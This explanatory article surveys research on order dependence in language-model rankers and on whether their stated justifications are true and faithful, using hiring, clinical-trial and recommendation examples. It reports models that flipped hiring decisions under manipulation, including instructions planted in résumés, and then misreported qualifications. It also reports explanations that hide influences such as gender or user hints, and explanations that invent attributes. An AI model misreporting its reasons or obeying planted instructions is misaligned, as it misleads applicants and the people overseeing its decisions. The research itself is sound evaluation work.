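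When there are no ties, the index is also the average share of pairs that two runs put in opposite orders. In the example, the three comparisons give 0, 1/6 and 1/6, which again average 0.11. For Qwen3-4B without further training, the index averaged 0.298 over 18 collections of search queries, so shuffling the documents reversed about 30% of the pairs.

### Equal quality, different decisions

Frohmann and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in five ways to show how much decisions can differ when ranking quality is nearly equal. For each collection, they chose a pass mark using half of the queries and tested it on the other half. They then shuffled the documents and compared the sets that passed, measuring overlap as the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

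| Version of Qwen3-4B | nDCG@10 | Order-dependence index | Overlap of sets that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.44 |
| No further training, scores averaged over ten orders | 0.465 | 0.180 | 0.71 |
| Trained on labels from one order | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.66 |
| Trained on labels averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.74 |
| Trained on shuffled lists | 0.455 | 0.129 | 0.76 |
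| Trained on shuffled lists with position weights | 0.454 | 0.128 | 0.76 |
| Trained with a consistency penalty | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.84 |

The five trained versions have almost the same ranking quality, with nDCG@10 scores within 0.010 of each other, but their overlaps range from 0.66 to 0.84.

This can happen with the four applicants. Their correct scores are 0.75 for B, 0.68 for A, 0.66 for D and 0.61 for C, so B, A and D pass if the pass mark is 0.65. Suppose a different input order lowers every score by 0.02. The ranking is still B, A, D, C, with a tau of 1 and the same nDCG@10, but D now has 0.64 and fails. The overlap between the two sets of passing applicants is 2/3.

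In the search experiment, the documents that passed under one order and failed under another were mostly close to the pass mark. About 22% of them were relevant, compared with 44% of those that passed under both. Losing them matters less than losing documents from the top of the list, but it still means missing some relevant ones.

Input order affected other decisions too. In a question-answering test, one model ranked passages and a second answered from the top five. With the untrained ranker, presenting the same passages in two different orders led to different answers 22% of the time. In another test, Qwen3-4B ranked four to eight possible responses to each prompt, presented in ten different orders. On 65% of prompts, its first choice was correct under some orders and wrong under others.

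GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026, had an nDCG@10 of 0.468, higher than any of the trained versions, but its rankings also varied, with an overlap of only 0.71. Part of this variation was unrelated to document order, since in a small check about 4% of its grades changed when the researchers repeated the same request with the documents in the same order.

GPT-5.4 also gave tied grades to nearly half of all pairs, so the results depended on how the program broke ties. Many sorting functions leave tied items in the order they arrived. With that rule, GPT-5.4's nDCG@10 rose to 0.511. But in the test with several responses, the pair of responses ranked first and last changed between input orders 85% of the time, compared with 49% under a tie-break that ignored input order. An employer could make the same mistake by sorting applicants by score in a spreadsheet and letting the original row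 order break ties.

### Consistency for pairs, for the whole set and for lists

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, measure order dependence at three levels:

- Pairwise instability compares how often one option beats another when the two come from different parts of the prompt, such as the beginning, middle and end. For each pair, it takes the highest of these rates minus the lowest, then averages over all pairs.
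- Global inconsistency finds the single ranking that best fits all the runs and measures what share of the pairwise preferences contradict it.
- Output consistency is the mean Kendall's tau between the lists.

For the three runs with the four applicants, the best-fitting ranking is B, A, D, C. The only contradiction is the order of A and D in one of the three runs, so global inconsistency is one third divided by six pairs, or 0.06. Global inconsistency can therefore be above zero without any cycle. Output consistency is 0.78.

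The researchers tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on film and book recommendations. An ordinary recommendation program first picked 15, 25 or 50 candidates for each user. The language model then ranked those candidates 20 times, with the list in a different order each time. The rankings came directly from the model's probabilities, so only the input order could change them.

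The study compared a single run with three remedies. One averages the rankings from three shuffled runs. Another, repeated selection, removes the model's first choice, shuffles the remaining options and prompts the model again. The third adapts STELLA, which first measures how the model responds when a relevant item appears in each position, then uses those measurements to update its estimates over up to ten runs.

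The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B with 25 films. The hit rate is the share of lists with at least one relevant film in the top five.

| Method | Runs per list | Hit rate | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 |
| Average of shuffled runs | 3 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 |
| STELLA, adapted | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.592 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 |
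| Repeated selection | 25 | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 |

STELLA had the best hit rate and the worst consistency for all three models on both datasets. Repeated selection was always the most consistent. The absolute values for pairwise instability are probably too high, because splitting 20 runs between all the combinations of positions leaves only a few runs for each combination. But the methods rank in the same order on the other two measures.

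Much of STELLA's hit rate may be due to chance. Every list of 25 contained at least one relevant item, so a random order would put one in the top five at least 20% of the time. STELLA's hit rates for books were only 23% to 26%, and its mean tau was as low as 0.12. The study doesn't include a random ranking, which would help to show how much of the hit rate is chance.

STELLA did remove the average advantage of any one position. In a single run, Llama placed films from early in the prompt in its top five less often than later ones. With STELLA, films from every position had roughly the same chance. But a program that ranked films at random would also give every position the same chance, and its lists would be inconsistent. An employer who checks only whether the first applicant in the prompt wins too often could miss this instability.

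### Averaging and repeated selection

The most direct remedy is to run the model on several random orders and average the scores. Frohmann and colleagues describe a score as the sum of two parts, the average over all possible orders and a residual that depends on the order used. If the K orders are independent random draws, averaging divides the variance of the residual by K:

variance after averaging = variance of one run / K

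Suppose an applicant's score varies with the order of the files, with a standard deviation of 4 points out of 100. Averaging over four orders reduces this to 2 points, and averaging over 16 reduces it to 1, so each halving requires four times as many runs.

For Qwen3-4B, averaging over ten orders lowered the order-dependence index from 0.298 to 0.180. The index fell less than the formula might imply because it counts reversed pairs, and options with almost equal scores can still swap when little variation is left. Averaging also improved ranking quality, raising nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.465.

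Four applicants can be listed in 24 orders, so an employer could try them all and remove the effect of order entirely. Twenty applicants can be listed in about 2.4 billion billion orders, which is too many to try. Rotating the list so that everyone appears once in each position takes far fewer runs, four for four applicants, and cancels any fixed bonus for position. It doesn't cancel the effect of neighbours, because B still comes directly after A in three of the four orders.

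Repeating the request without shuffling doesn't help in the same way, because all K runs share the same order residual and averaging doesn't remove it. More samples may not improve quality much either. In *Beyond Sampling*, Do, Han and colleagues (2026) generated up to eight lists for the same task and used the model, or the overlap between lists, to pick one. Adding more lists brought no steady improvement. Their own method has the model rank the eight lists and gives each item credit for its place in every list. This improved nDCG@10 but took more than twice as long as picking a list by overlap, about 16 hours instead of 7 on one dataset. They measured ranking quality but didn't test whether the final list stayed the same when the input order changed.

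Repeated selection was the most consistent remedy in the recommendation study, with a mean tau of 0.76 to 0.83 for lists of 25. It is also slow, because each choice has to wait for the one before it and the model has more to process. It processes 25 descriptions, then 24, then 23 and so on, for a total of 325 descriptions, which is 13 times as many as in a single run.

### Calibration

Calibration estimates the model's preference for each position and subtracts it. With two options, this takes only one extra request. Zeng and colleagues use the log-odds of the model's answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the log-odds favour A by 1.2 when A comes first and favour D by 0.8 when D comes first, so the model picks the first applicant both times. Halving the difference gives 0.2 in A's favour, which corresponds to a 55% probability that A is better.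 This cancels the first position's advantage of 1.0.

This is exact only if the first position always adds the same amount to the log-odds. It also doubles the number of requests and doesn't address cycles. To deal with cycles, Zeng and colleagues combine rankings from different sorting algorithms or models. One of their methods, the Borda count, gives each option points for its place in each list and adds them up.

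They also tried adding an example to the prompt to show that swapping two passages shouldn't change the verdict. On a scale where 0 is neutral and ±0.5 is the strongest possible bias, Llama 3 70B's bias improved from 0.46 to −0.03. But GPT-4's went from 0.04 to −0.40, a strong new preference for the first passage.

For longer lists, *Learning from Emptiness* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces every document with blank text and runs the model once more. Any remaining preference must come from the positions or their labels. With four blank documents, each should have a 0.25 probability of coming first. If the first one gets 0.40, the method subtracts some multiple of the extra 0.15 from the result for the real documents, and subtracts more when the model is less certain.

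This correction raised the average nDCG@10 of a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 0.499 to 0.549 on general web searches. A model with 7 billion parameters gained only 0.002. Frohmann and colleagues tried the same correction on Qwen3-4B, using its grades instead of a generated list, and found no measurable improvement in quality or in the overlap between the sets of documents that passed. If neighbouring documents cause most of the variation, as their results suggest, blank documents can't reveal it. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

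### Changing the model

People who can modify the model have two further remedies. One is to change its attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. *One Pass, Any Order*, by Bito and colleagues, describes InvariRank, which prevents each option from drawing on the others and treats every option as if it came directly after the context. Each option's score then depends only on the context and the option itself.

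After training on film and book recommendations, InvariRank's mean tau was 0.98 to 0.99 in a single run, compared with 0.74 to 0.89 for models with the same training and ordinary attention. Most of the improvement came from blocking attention between options. For Llama on the film data, that change alone gave a tau of 0.92, while adjusting the positions alone gave 0.54. InvariRank also lowered nDCG@10 by 2% to 10%. The model can no longer compare the options directly, which could matter when their differences are subtle.

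Changing a model's attention without retraining it can make its rankings worse and more order-dependent. When Frohmann and colleagues tried a related method on Qwen3-4B, nDCG@10 fell by 0.122 on one collection, while the order-dependence index rose by 0.114.

Pointwise prompts, which present each item separately, give the same independence without any change to the model. They worsen results on some tasks but not others. The version of Qwen3-4B with the consistency penalty ranked search results equally well with one or 20 per prompt. On questions that required several passages, showing the passages together raised nDCG@10 by 0.043. Showing the alternatives together also helped the model pick correct answers to maths problems, but made it worse on a test designed to include misleading responses.

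The other option is to train the model to be more consistent. Qiao and colleagues arranged their training examples so that each passage appeared in many positions, and gave more weight to rare moves from an input position to an output position. The resulting model performed almost equally well wherever they put the relevant passage. It did slightly worse than an existing model when that passage was among the first three, because it no longer benefited from favouring the top. They mainly measured ranking quality, so the results don't show how often the full list changed. When Frohmann and colleagues adapted the method, the weights made no measurable difference beyond that of shuffling the training lists.

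Frohmann and colleagues penalise inconsistency directly. During training, the model scores the same documents in two random orders and minimises:

training loss = error in relevance + λ × variance of each document's score across orders

The number λ sets the weight given to consistency. The error term is necessary because a model could otherwise minimise the loss by giving every document the same score. When the researchers left out the error term, the model became consistent but stopped distinguishing relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

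With both terms, the order-dependence index fell to 0.083, compared with 0.209 for ordinary training on one order. The set of documents above the pass mark was more stable with a single run of this model than with the average of ten runs of the untrained one. Averaging ten runs of the trained model raised the overlap between sets further, to 0.95. Training took about 90 hours of processor time on specialised chips, after which each ranking took no more computation than before. The method requires a model whose weights the user can change, and it reduces order dependence without eliminating it. The trained model was also still sensitive to other irrelevant changes, such as replacing the numbers that label the documents with Roman numerals.

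### Stable rankings that are still wrong

A model that gives availability too much weight might return B, D, A, C for all 24 orders of the four files. Its order-dependence index would be 0, even though it wrongly put D above A every time. None of these remedies can correct a mistake the model makes regardless of order.

Averaging over orders does not always improve accuracy. When Frohmann and colleagues had the untrained model choose the best of several different responses to a prompt, averaging over ten orders raised its accuracy from 59% to 71% on one test. On another, accuracy stayed at 71%, even though the order of the responses determined whether the model was right on 58% of the prompts. Averaging corrected some wrong choices but made about as many right ones wrong.

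Some users avoid visible changes by always listing the options in the same order. This makes the result easier to reproduce, but the ranking still depends on the order chosen, which may not be a good one. Qwen3-4B's nDCG@10 was 0.370 when it received search results in the search engine's order and 0.415 when it received them in a random order. Frohmann and colleagues found that batching caused the difference. Neighbouring search results tend to be of similar quality, so some batches contained mostly strong documents and others mostly weak ones, and the same grade meant something different in each.

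In hiring, a fixed order can also turn a random disadvantage into a permanent one. Suppose an employer always lists applicants alphabetically and the model ranks files near the end higher. Applicants called Adams would be at a disadvantage for every job, and repeating the ranking would not reveal this because it would give the same list each time. Shuffling the files for each vacancy would at least spread the disadvantage across applicants, and shuffling them several times for the same vacancy would reveal the model's bias.

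## Are the reasons a model gives true of the options?

A model can rank the options correctly, and produce the same ranking for every input order, and still give false reasons for it. This matters because a recruiter may repeat those reasons to an applicant or rely on them when deciding whether to overrule the model.

Suppose the model returns B, A, D, C, which is the employer's own order, and writes that B ranks first because B has the most experience. B deserves first place for skills and availability, but scores 0.6 for experience, behind A with 0.8 and C with 0.9. Experience is the only criterion on which C scores highest. If C asks for feedback and the employer passes on the model's reason, C will be wrongly told that B had more experience.

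### Five ways to be wrong about four applicants

A false comparison like this is one of several errors a justification can contain. The examples below assume that each file holds only the three scores.

| Error | Statement in the justification | What the employer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attribute | "B has managed a team." | No file mentions management. |
| Fact moved from one option to another | "A is fully available." | D has the 1.0 for availability. A has 0.5. |
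| False comparison | "C is more available than A." | C has 0.2 and A has 0.5. |
| Claimed absence of something present | "C's file gives no availability." | C's file gives 0.2. |
| Criterion nobody asked for | "A ranks above D because the job calls for leadership." | The employer named experience, skills and availability. |

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source doesn't contain. The moved fact, the false comparison and the claimed absence are intrinsic. The invented attribute is extrinsic. B may well have managed a team, but neither the employer nor the model could determine that from the files.

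The leadership example is also extrinsic, but the error is about the employer's request, not the applicants. Even if A has led a team, the justification misstates what the job requires. Anyone checking for this error needs the instructions as well as the applicants' files.

A fact moved from one option to another is easy to miss because it does appear in the prompt. Someone who searches for "1.0" will find it and must then notice that it belongs to D. A claim that something is missing takes longer to check, because one sentence anywhere in a long CV can refute it. In a small pilot reported in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) found that about 32% of specific rejections named a defect that the model's own input refuted.

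### Checking one claim at a time

A justification usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole paragraph doesn't show which statements are false. In claim-by-claim checking, the checker splits the justification into statements that can each be true or false on their own, looks for the passage relevant to each, and marks each statement as supported, contradicted or absent from the text.

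Splitting a reason into separate claims needs care. *FECT* (2025), a paper on language models' answers about customer-service calls, splits the sentence "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery caused the annoyance. If the customer was annoyed about the price instead, the first three claims could be true and only the last would be false.

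Here is the method applied to a short justification: "B ranks first, with the most experience and the best skills. A comes second, having led a team and being more available than C."

| Claim | Relevant passage | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| B has the most experience | B 0.6, A 0.8, C 0.9, D 0.5 | Contradicted |
| B has the best skills | B 0.9, A 0.6, C 0.4, D 0.7 | Supported |
| A has led a team | None | Absent |
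| A is more available than C | A 0.5, C 0.2 | Supported |

Two of the four claims have support, so the justification is 50% accurate. Leaving out the absent claim, because nobody can show it to be false, raises the figure to 67%. Counting whole justifications instead of claims lowers it to 0%, because the only justification in the sample contains an error. Published error rates are calculated in all three ways, so they are hard to compare unless each paper states which one it used.

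A program can check any claim about recorded values. It can look up B's experience, compare A with C, and test "the most experience" against all four files. It can also confirm that a quoted sentence appears word for word in the right applicant's file, and that each stated criterion is on the employer's list. Claims about prose usually need a reader to decide, for example, whether running a weekly clinic counts as management, or whether a cover letter supports "strong communicator". A claim that a CV doesn't mention something also needs a reader, because a program that searches for "nursing licence" will miss an applicant who wrote "registered nurse".

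A second language model can do the splitting and the reading, which makes large studies affordable, but its mistakes then affect the measured error rate. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) lists this among its method's limitations.

Claim checking also can't detect a reason that is true but incomplete. Suppose the employer rejects anyone with availability below 0.4 or skills below 0.5. C has availability of 0.2 and skills of 0.4, so C fails both tests. The model gives C only one reason, the low availability. C rearranges other commitments, applies again and is rejected for skills.

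Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem with 20 language models and seven sets of rules for computer access and US benefits. In six of the seven, when several rules independently denied a request, fixing the problem named in one correct reason almost never reversed the decision. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct detected explanations with this fault little better than chance. A strong model did detect them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Asking open models for every rule that applied improved their explanations, except those with no room to improve.

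### Decisions, labels and reasons in hiring

In the second part of their hiring study, Roy and colleagues examined the justifications given by the same four open-weight models. The models judged whether the candidate met each required qualification, gave reasons, and decided whether to shortlist or reject the candidate. The researchers compared each model's ordinary answer with its answer for the same résumé when someone tried to manipulate the result, either a staff member without the necessary permission or a candidate who had put instructions in the résumé.

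In 2,191 such pairs, the ordinary decision was the opposite of what the manipulator wanted. For each, they recorded whether the attempt had introduced a new problem in the justification, such as a label that contradicted the résumé or a reason that contradicted the decision.

| Model | New problems when the decision reversed | New problems when the decision stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 42 of 42 | 5 of 491 |
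| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 24 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 19 of 19 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 609 |
| All four | 93 of 93 (100%) | 8 of 2,098 (0.4%) |

The 100% is to be expected if the ordinary decision was right. The résumé was the same in both answers, so no accurate account of the qualifications could justify the opposite decision. To justify it, the model had to misreport a qualification, treat an invalid exception as valid, or contradict itself. The eight cases in the last column are more surprising, because the model resisted the manipulation but its justification still got worse.

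The problem is much easier to notice in some cases than in others. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the decision changed from reject to shortlist, a label changed from not met to met, and the stated reason changed to match. Because all three agreed, an employer could discover the error only by checking the résumé. In another example, the model rejected the candidate but gave reasons for shortlisting them. A recruiter would probably notice that contradiction, and a program that compared the labels with the decision might catch it too.

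The 0.4% counts only problems that the attempted manipulation added, so it leaves out any false label that appeared in both answers. It is therefore not an error rate for ordinary requests, which Roy and colleagues don't report separately. The closest evidence is their checklist test, in which the models often failed to notice a missing requirement even without manipulation. That test covered labels, not written reasons, but a model that marks a missing qualification as present is unlikely to describe it correctly in prose.

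### Matching patients to clinical trials

Medicine has better measurements of written explanations than hiring does. A clinical trial publishes criteria for including and excluding patients, and a matching system compares these with a patient's notes. Because each criterion is narrow and definite, a doctor can check the model's explanation against it.

*Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrialGPT, which ranks clinical trials for a patient. For each of a trial's eligibility criteria, the model writes an explanation, lists the relevant sentences in the patient's notes, and then assigns a label such as "included" or "not enough information". Three physicians reviewed GPT-4's output for 1,015 patient-criterion pairs and agreed on a verdict for each. They judged 87.8% of the explanations correct, 9.66% partly correct and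 2.56% incorrect.

These rates are for single criteria. The sample covered 105 patient-trial pairs, with nearly ten criteria each. If errors were independent, only about 28% of pairs would have a correct explanation for every criterion, or about 78% if partly correct explanations also counted. Errors probably cluster in the harder cases, so the true shares are likely to be higher. Still, a doctor who reads the whole explanation for one trial should expect to find something wrong fairly often.

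The researchers examined the 26 outputs marked incorrect. In eight, the model had answered "not enough information" although the notes implied the answer, which is close to claiming that something present is absent. In four, it lacked medical knowledge, such as the fact that two terms were synonyms. Seven came from confusion between overlapping labels, partly because of how the labels were defined.

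GPT-4 is now an old model, and the patients were synthetic. The even older InstructGPT did worse on the labels. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which it judged 72% of criteria correctly, against 87% for TrialGPT, though on different patients. Explanations have probably improved since 2024 as well, but few studies have measured this directly. In 2025, *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* still recommended that researchers measure the accuracy of these explanations against qualified staff.

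*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests VERDICT, a system that uses language models to extract the criteria and the patient's details. It marks each detail as observed in the notes, assumed under a stated policy or unresolved. A logic program then makes the decision, and a language model puts the result into prose. Without knowing which system had written each explanation, a clinician compared VERDICT's with those of two systems in which a language model decides directly. On a 1-to-5 scale for whether claims could be traced to the patient's notes or to a stated assumption, VERDICT averaged 5.00 against 4.25 in the comparison with one system, and 4.81 against 3.88 in the comparison with the other.

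Each comparison used only 16 patient-trial pairs, and the ratings aren't error rates. The researchers chose the pairs so that VERDICT's decision disagreed with the reference label in half of each sample, yet in one sample every explanation got full marks for traceability. Some of the labels may be wrong, since a panel of GPT-5 judges assigned them and a clinician only partly checked them. But the ratings are consistent with the definitions, which allow every claim to be traceable even when the decision is wrong.

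Missing information probably accounts for much of this. On a separate benchmark, the judgement of VERDICT running on GPT-5-mini differed from the official one in 59 of 363 cases. In 31 of these, the notes didn't mention something the trial required, and VERDICT had filled the gap differently from the benchmark. Only ten came from misreading the text. A doctor can correct assumptions that an explanation lists, but a model that writes "the patient has normal kidney function" when the notes don't mention kidneys has invented an attribute.

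### Recommendations and search results

Shops and streaming services also give reasons for their rankings, and a program can check those reasons against the catalogue. Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, tested explanations for recommended films, books and restaurants. Twelve experts rated from 1 to 5 how faithful the explanations seemed, and a program compared the attributes in the explanations with the catalogue data.

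| System | Experts' rating | Accuracy in the automated check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.02 | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.58 | 76.2% |
| P5, an older model trained for recommendation | 3.45 | 84.3% |
| Conventional recommender with fixed templates | 3.78 | 97.1% |

The experts rated GPT-4 highest, although its explanations were much less accurate than those from the templates. A template only inserts recorded values into a set sentence, so its explanations are accurate but dull. Even an expert's impression that an explanation is faithful is therefore a poor substitute for checking it against the recorded values.

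The exact percentages deserve less weight. Mehta describes the remaining 18.3% for GPT-4 as explanations with factual errors, but the paper's formula divides verified claims by all claims, so the 18.3% would include claims that the catalogue could neither confirm nor refute, such as that a film is moving. The paper's reference list also contains errors, which is another reason to wait for a second study before relying on its numbers.

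Its general finding does have support from *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, which found that explanation models scored very well on similarity to reference texts but badly when the researchers checked individual statements. Both results are possible because similarity measures reward shared wording. "B ranks first because B has the best skills" is true of the four applicants. Replacing "skills" with "availability" makes it false, since D has more, but eight of the nine words stay the same.

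The study measured precision, the share of an explanation's statements that the evidence supports, and recall, the share of the relevant evidence that the explanation covers. The models did poorly on both, so their explanations included fabricated claims and left out relevant evidence. The three marks for individual claims don't record these omissions.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points to missing or outdated knowledge as a cause of invented reasons, for example about newly released items or a user's changing tastes. This should be less of a problem when the prompt contains full descriptions, as it usually does in hiring. But candidates' files have gaps too, and asking for reasons can encourage a model to fill them. *FECT* describes a model that had to say why a customer had called when the recording contained only a voicemail. It answered "the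 management system".

There is less evidence on search results. Islam and Zhao (2025), in *How Reliable are LLMs for Reasoning on the Re-ranking task?*, used a small collection of environmental and Earth science texts and found that some ways of training a model to reorder documents produced better explanations than others. They suspect that some training methods teach a model to score well on the evaluation without accurately understanding the texts. If so, a good nDCG@10 score does not indicate how good the model's reasons are.

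### Does citing a passage reduce fabrication?

One safeguard is to make the model quote the passage behind each claim. This should make invented attributes easier to catch, because a program can reject any quotation that isn't in the applicant's file.

Physicians judged 90.1% of the sentences TrialGPT cited to be relevant, and TrialGPT found 87.9% of the sentences they considered relevant. On a combined measure it scored 88.6%, within the human experts' range of 86.9% to 91.5%. VERDICT, which also links its claims to evidence, got better traceability ratings than competing systems.

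Neither result shows that citing caused the accuracy. Jin and colleagues didn't report a version of TrialGPT without citations, and VERDICT differs from its competitors in several other ways, including who or what makes the decision. A proper test would run the same model on the same applicants with and without an instruction to cite, then have people count the fabricated claims without knowing which instruction the model was given.

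A correct citation can also accompany a false conclusion. In another of Roy and colleagues' examples, a label changed to "not met" even though the evidence the model reported still showed that the candidate had the qualification. A program that checked only whether the quotation was genuine would have accepted this result. Likewise, a genuine quotation from A's file about A's experience can't establish that A has more experience than C.

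Passages may not help much when another language model does the checking, either. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had models review answers that depended on which version of a document's clause was current. Two of the more capable reviewers, Qwen 2.5 14B and a Gemma model, flagged correct answers at least as often as they caught faulty ones for the right reason when they saw both versions of the clause. Adding a quotation from the amending document changed the share of faults they caught by −4 and +9 percentage points. A line giving the clause's status raised it by 45 and 40 points over showing both versions alone. The reviewers could also answer that they could not confirm something, but neither did so for any of 42 faults when shown only the two versions.

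These are small open models doing a different task, so the numbers won't carry over to hiring. The contrast between a quotation and a status line is still suggestive, because the reviewer had to work out the relevant fact from the quotation but could read it directly in the status line. For the four applicants, the equivalent of the status line would be a line computed from the files, "most experience: C, 0.9", placed next to the claim that B has the most.

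## Do the reasons describe what decided the ranking?

The applicants' files can show whether a reason is true, but finding out whether it affected the ranking takes an experiment.

### Omitted factors and reasons with no effect

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. A factor influences the answer if changing that factor alone changes what the model answers, or how often it gives each answer.

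Suppose the model ranks A above D and explains that A has more experience. The employer lowers A's experience score from 0.8 to 0.5 and D moves ahead, so experience affected the ranking. The employer then restores A's score and lists D's file before A's, and D moves ahead again. The order of the files also affected the ranking, so the justification was incomplete. If lowering A's score had changed nothing, the justification would have been true but unsound.

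Luo and colleagues give a real example of an omission, taken from a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues. The study asked GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The researchers then swapped only the genders and ran each version 100 times.

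| | Older man, younger woman | Older woman, younger man |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose the older candidate | 26% | 70% |
| Model chose the younger candidate | 74% | 30% |
| Explanations citing traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations citing age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations citing gender | 0% | 0% |

The swap moved the result by 44 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in 100 runs, yet no explanation mentioned gender. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own. One reason given for favouring the younger woman was that only her description mentioned problem-solving. One reason given for favouring the older woman was that someone of her age had probably gained more experience of life and work. Both versions of the question included the problem-solving and the age gap, and a reader who saw only one version would have had no reason to suspect gender.

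Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each factor in a question, they measure how much the answers change when the factor changes and how often the explanations mention it, then calculate the correlation between the two. The correlation would be close to 1 if a model's explanations mentioned influential factors often and irrelevant ones rarely. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, gender has an effect of 0.44 here and a mention rate of 0.

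*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) documented such omissions in chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Social stereotypes sometimes influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The questions described two people who differed in one respect, such as age, race or disability, and asked something the text didn't settle. In one example, two women sit on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and the model has to say which of them knew her material. Writing the reasons first allows them to influence the answer, but it doesn't ensure that they include everything that influenced it.

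Newer models' explanations can also omit what influenced their answers. Luo and colleagues added a remark to multiple-choice questions stating that the user liked one of the options. When this hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the hint in about 23% of cases and Gemma 4 12B in 12%, after an adjustment for answers that changed by chance. When the models were told to ignore the user's opinion and the hint still changed their answer, Qwen acknowledged it 2% of the time and Gemma never did.

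Their remedy changes the answer to fit the explanation. A second model lists the factors in the question, marks those the explanation mentions and deletes the rest. The original model answers the shortened question. In the nursing example, this would delete the candidates' genders. On the hint questions, the correlation between effect and mention rate rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The researchers measured this only on questions where the hint had already changed the answer, so the gain on ordinary questions is probably smaller. The method also can't delete an influence that isn't a fact in the text. If A ranked above D because A's file came first, the shortened prompt would still have to list one of them first.

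### Supplying the fact that was missing

Looking for omissions is hard because nobody knows in advance what the model left out. It is easier to start from a reason the model did give. Rastogi does this with rejections. If a model rejects an option because its description lacks some fact, an experimenter can add the fact and see whether the model changes its mind. The test has four steps:

1. The model reads a question and short profiles of four or six candidates, and picks one.
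2. The experimenter asks which candidate it ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacks.
3. The experimenter adds a sentence stating the missing fact to that profile.
4. The model answers the question again in a new prompt, without seeing its earlier answer.

In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. The stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director who died in 2010 from another film's profile, changed the title in it and added it to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*. The sentence wasn't true of that film, but that didn't matter for the test because the stated reason was only that the information was missing. The model then picked *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

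That switch alone proves little, because any edit to a profile might change the model's choice. Rastogi therefore tried a control sentence, an irrelevant one of about the same length, in this case about a season of Chilean football. Rastogi also tried each of the two sentences in a control location, the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. None of these three edits changed the model's choice. Asking again without any edit didn't change it either, in this case or any of the other 1,263, because Rastogi had set the models to always pick the most likely token.

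The clearest evidence that stated reasons matter comes from a run in which three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose between four candidates. In 25 cases, the model switched to the rejected candidate after receiving the missing fact but not after receiving the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). It excludes the more than 90% of cases in which the two sentences had the same result.

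Rastogi made twelve comparisons of this kind, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look convincing by luck. The Holm correction accounts for this by raising the p-values. The table gives each odds ratio with its corrected p-value in brackets, and a corrected p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Comparison | Original models, four options | Other models, four options | Original models, six options |
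|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 3.57 (0.021) | 1.67 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Missing fact, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.00) | 2.04 (0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.00) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

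Only four of the twelve comparisons passed. Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect of the missing fact at the unmentioned candidate with four options, and that comparison failed (2.83). The same comparison passed with six options, but only because of one model, Mistral 7B. The result for the missing fact's location (2.04) no longer passed when the analysis excluded answers that ranked a candidate lower without claiming that anything was missing. No comparison passed with the second set of models, all three derived from the Qwen family, but there were too few cases to rule out an effect.

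Rastogi's strongest result concerns where a sentence is added, not the stated reasons. With six options, an identical irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the rejected candidate's profile than to the unmentioned candidate's, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected candidate may have been the runner-up. Before any edit, the models gave it more than twice the probability of the unmentioned one, so a smaller change could be enough to make it the top choice. Rastogi's test of this explanation was inconclusive, and nearly all the usable cases came from one model. Either way, an employer who adds a missing licence to the runner-up's CV and sees the model change its choice can't conclude that the licence caused the change without also trying an irrelevant sentence in the same place.

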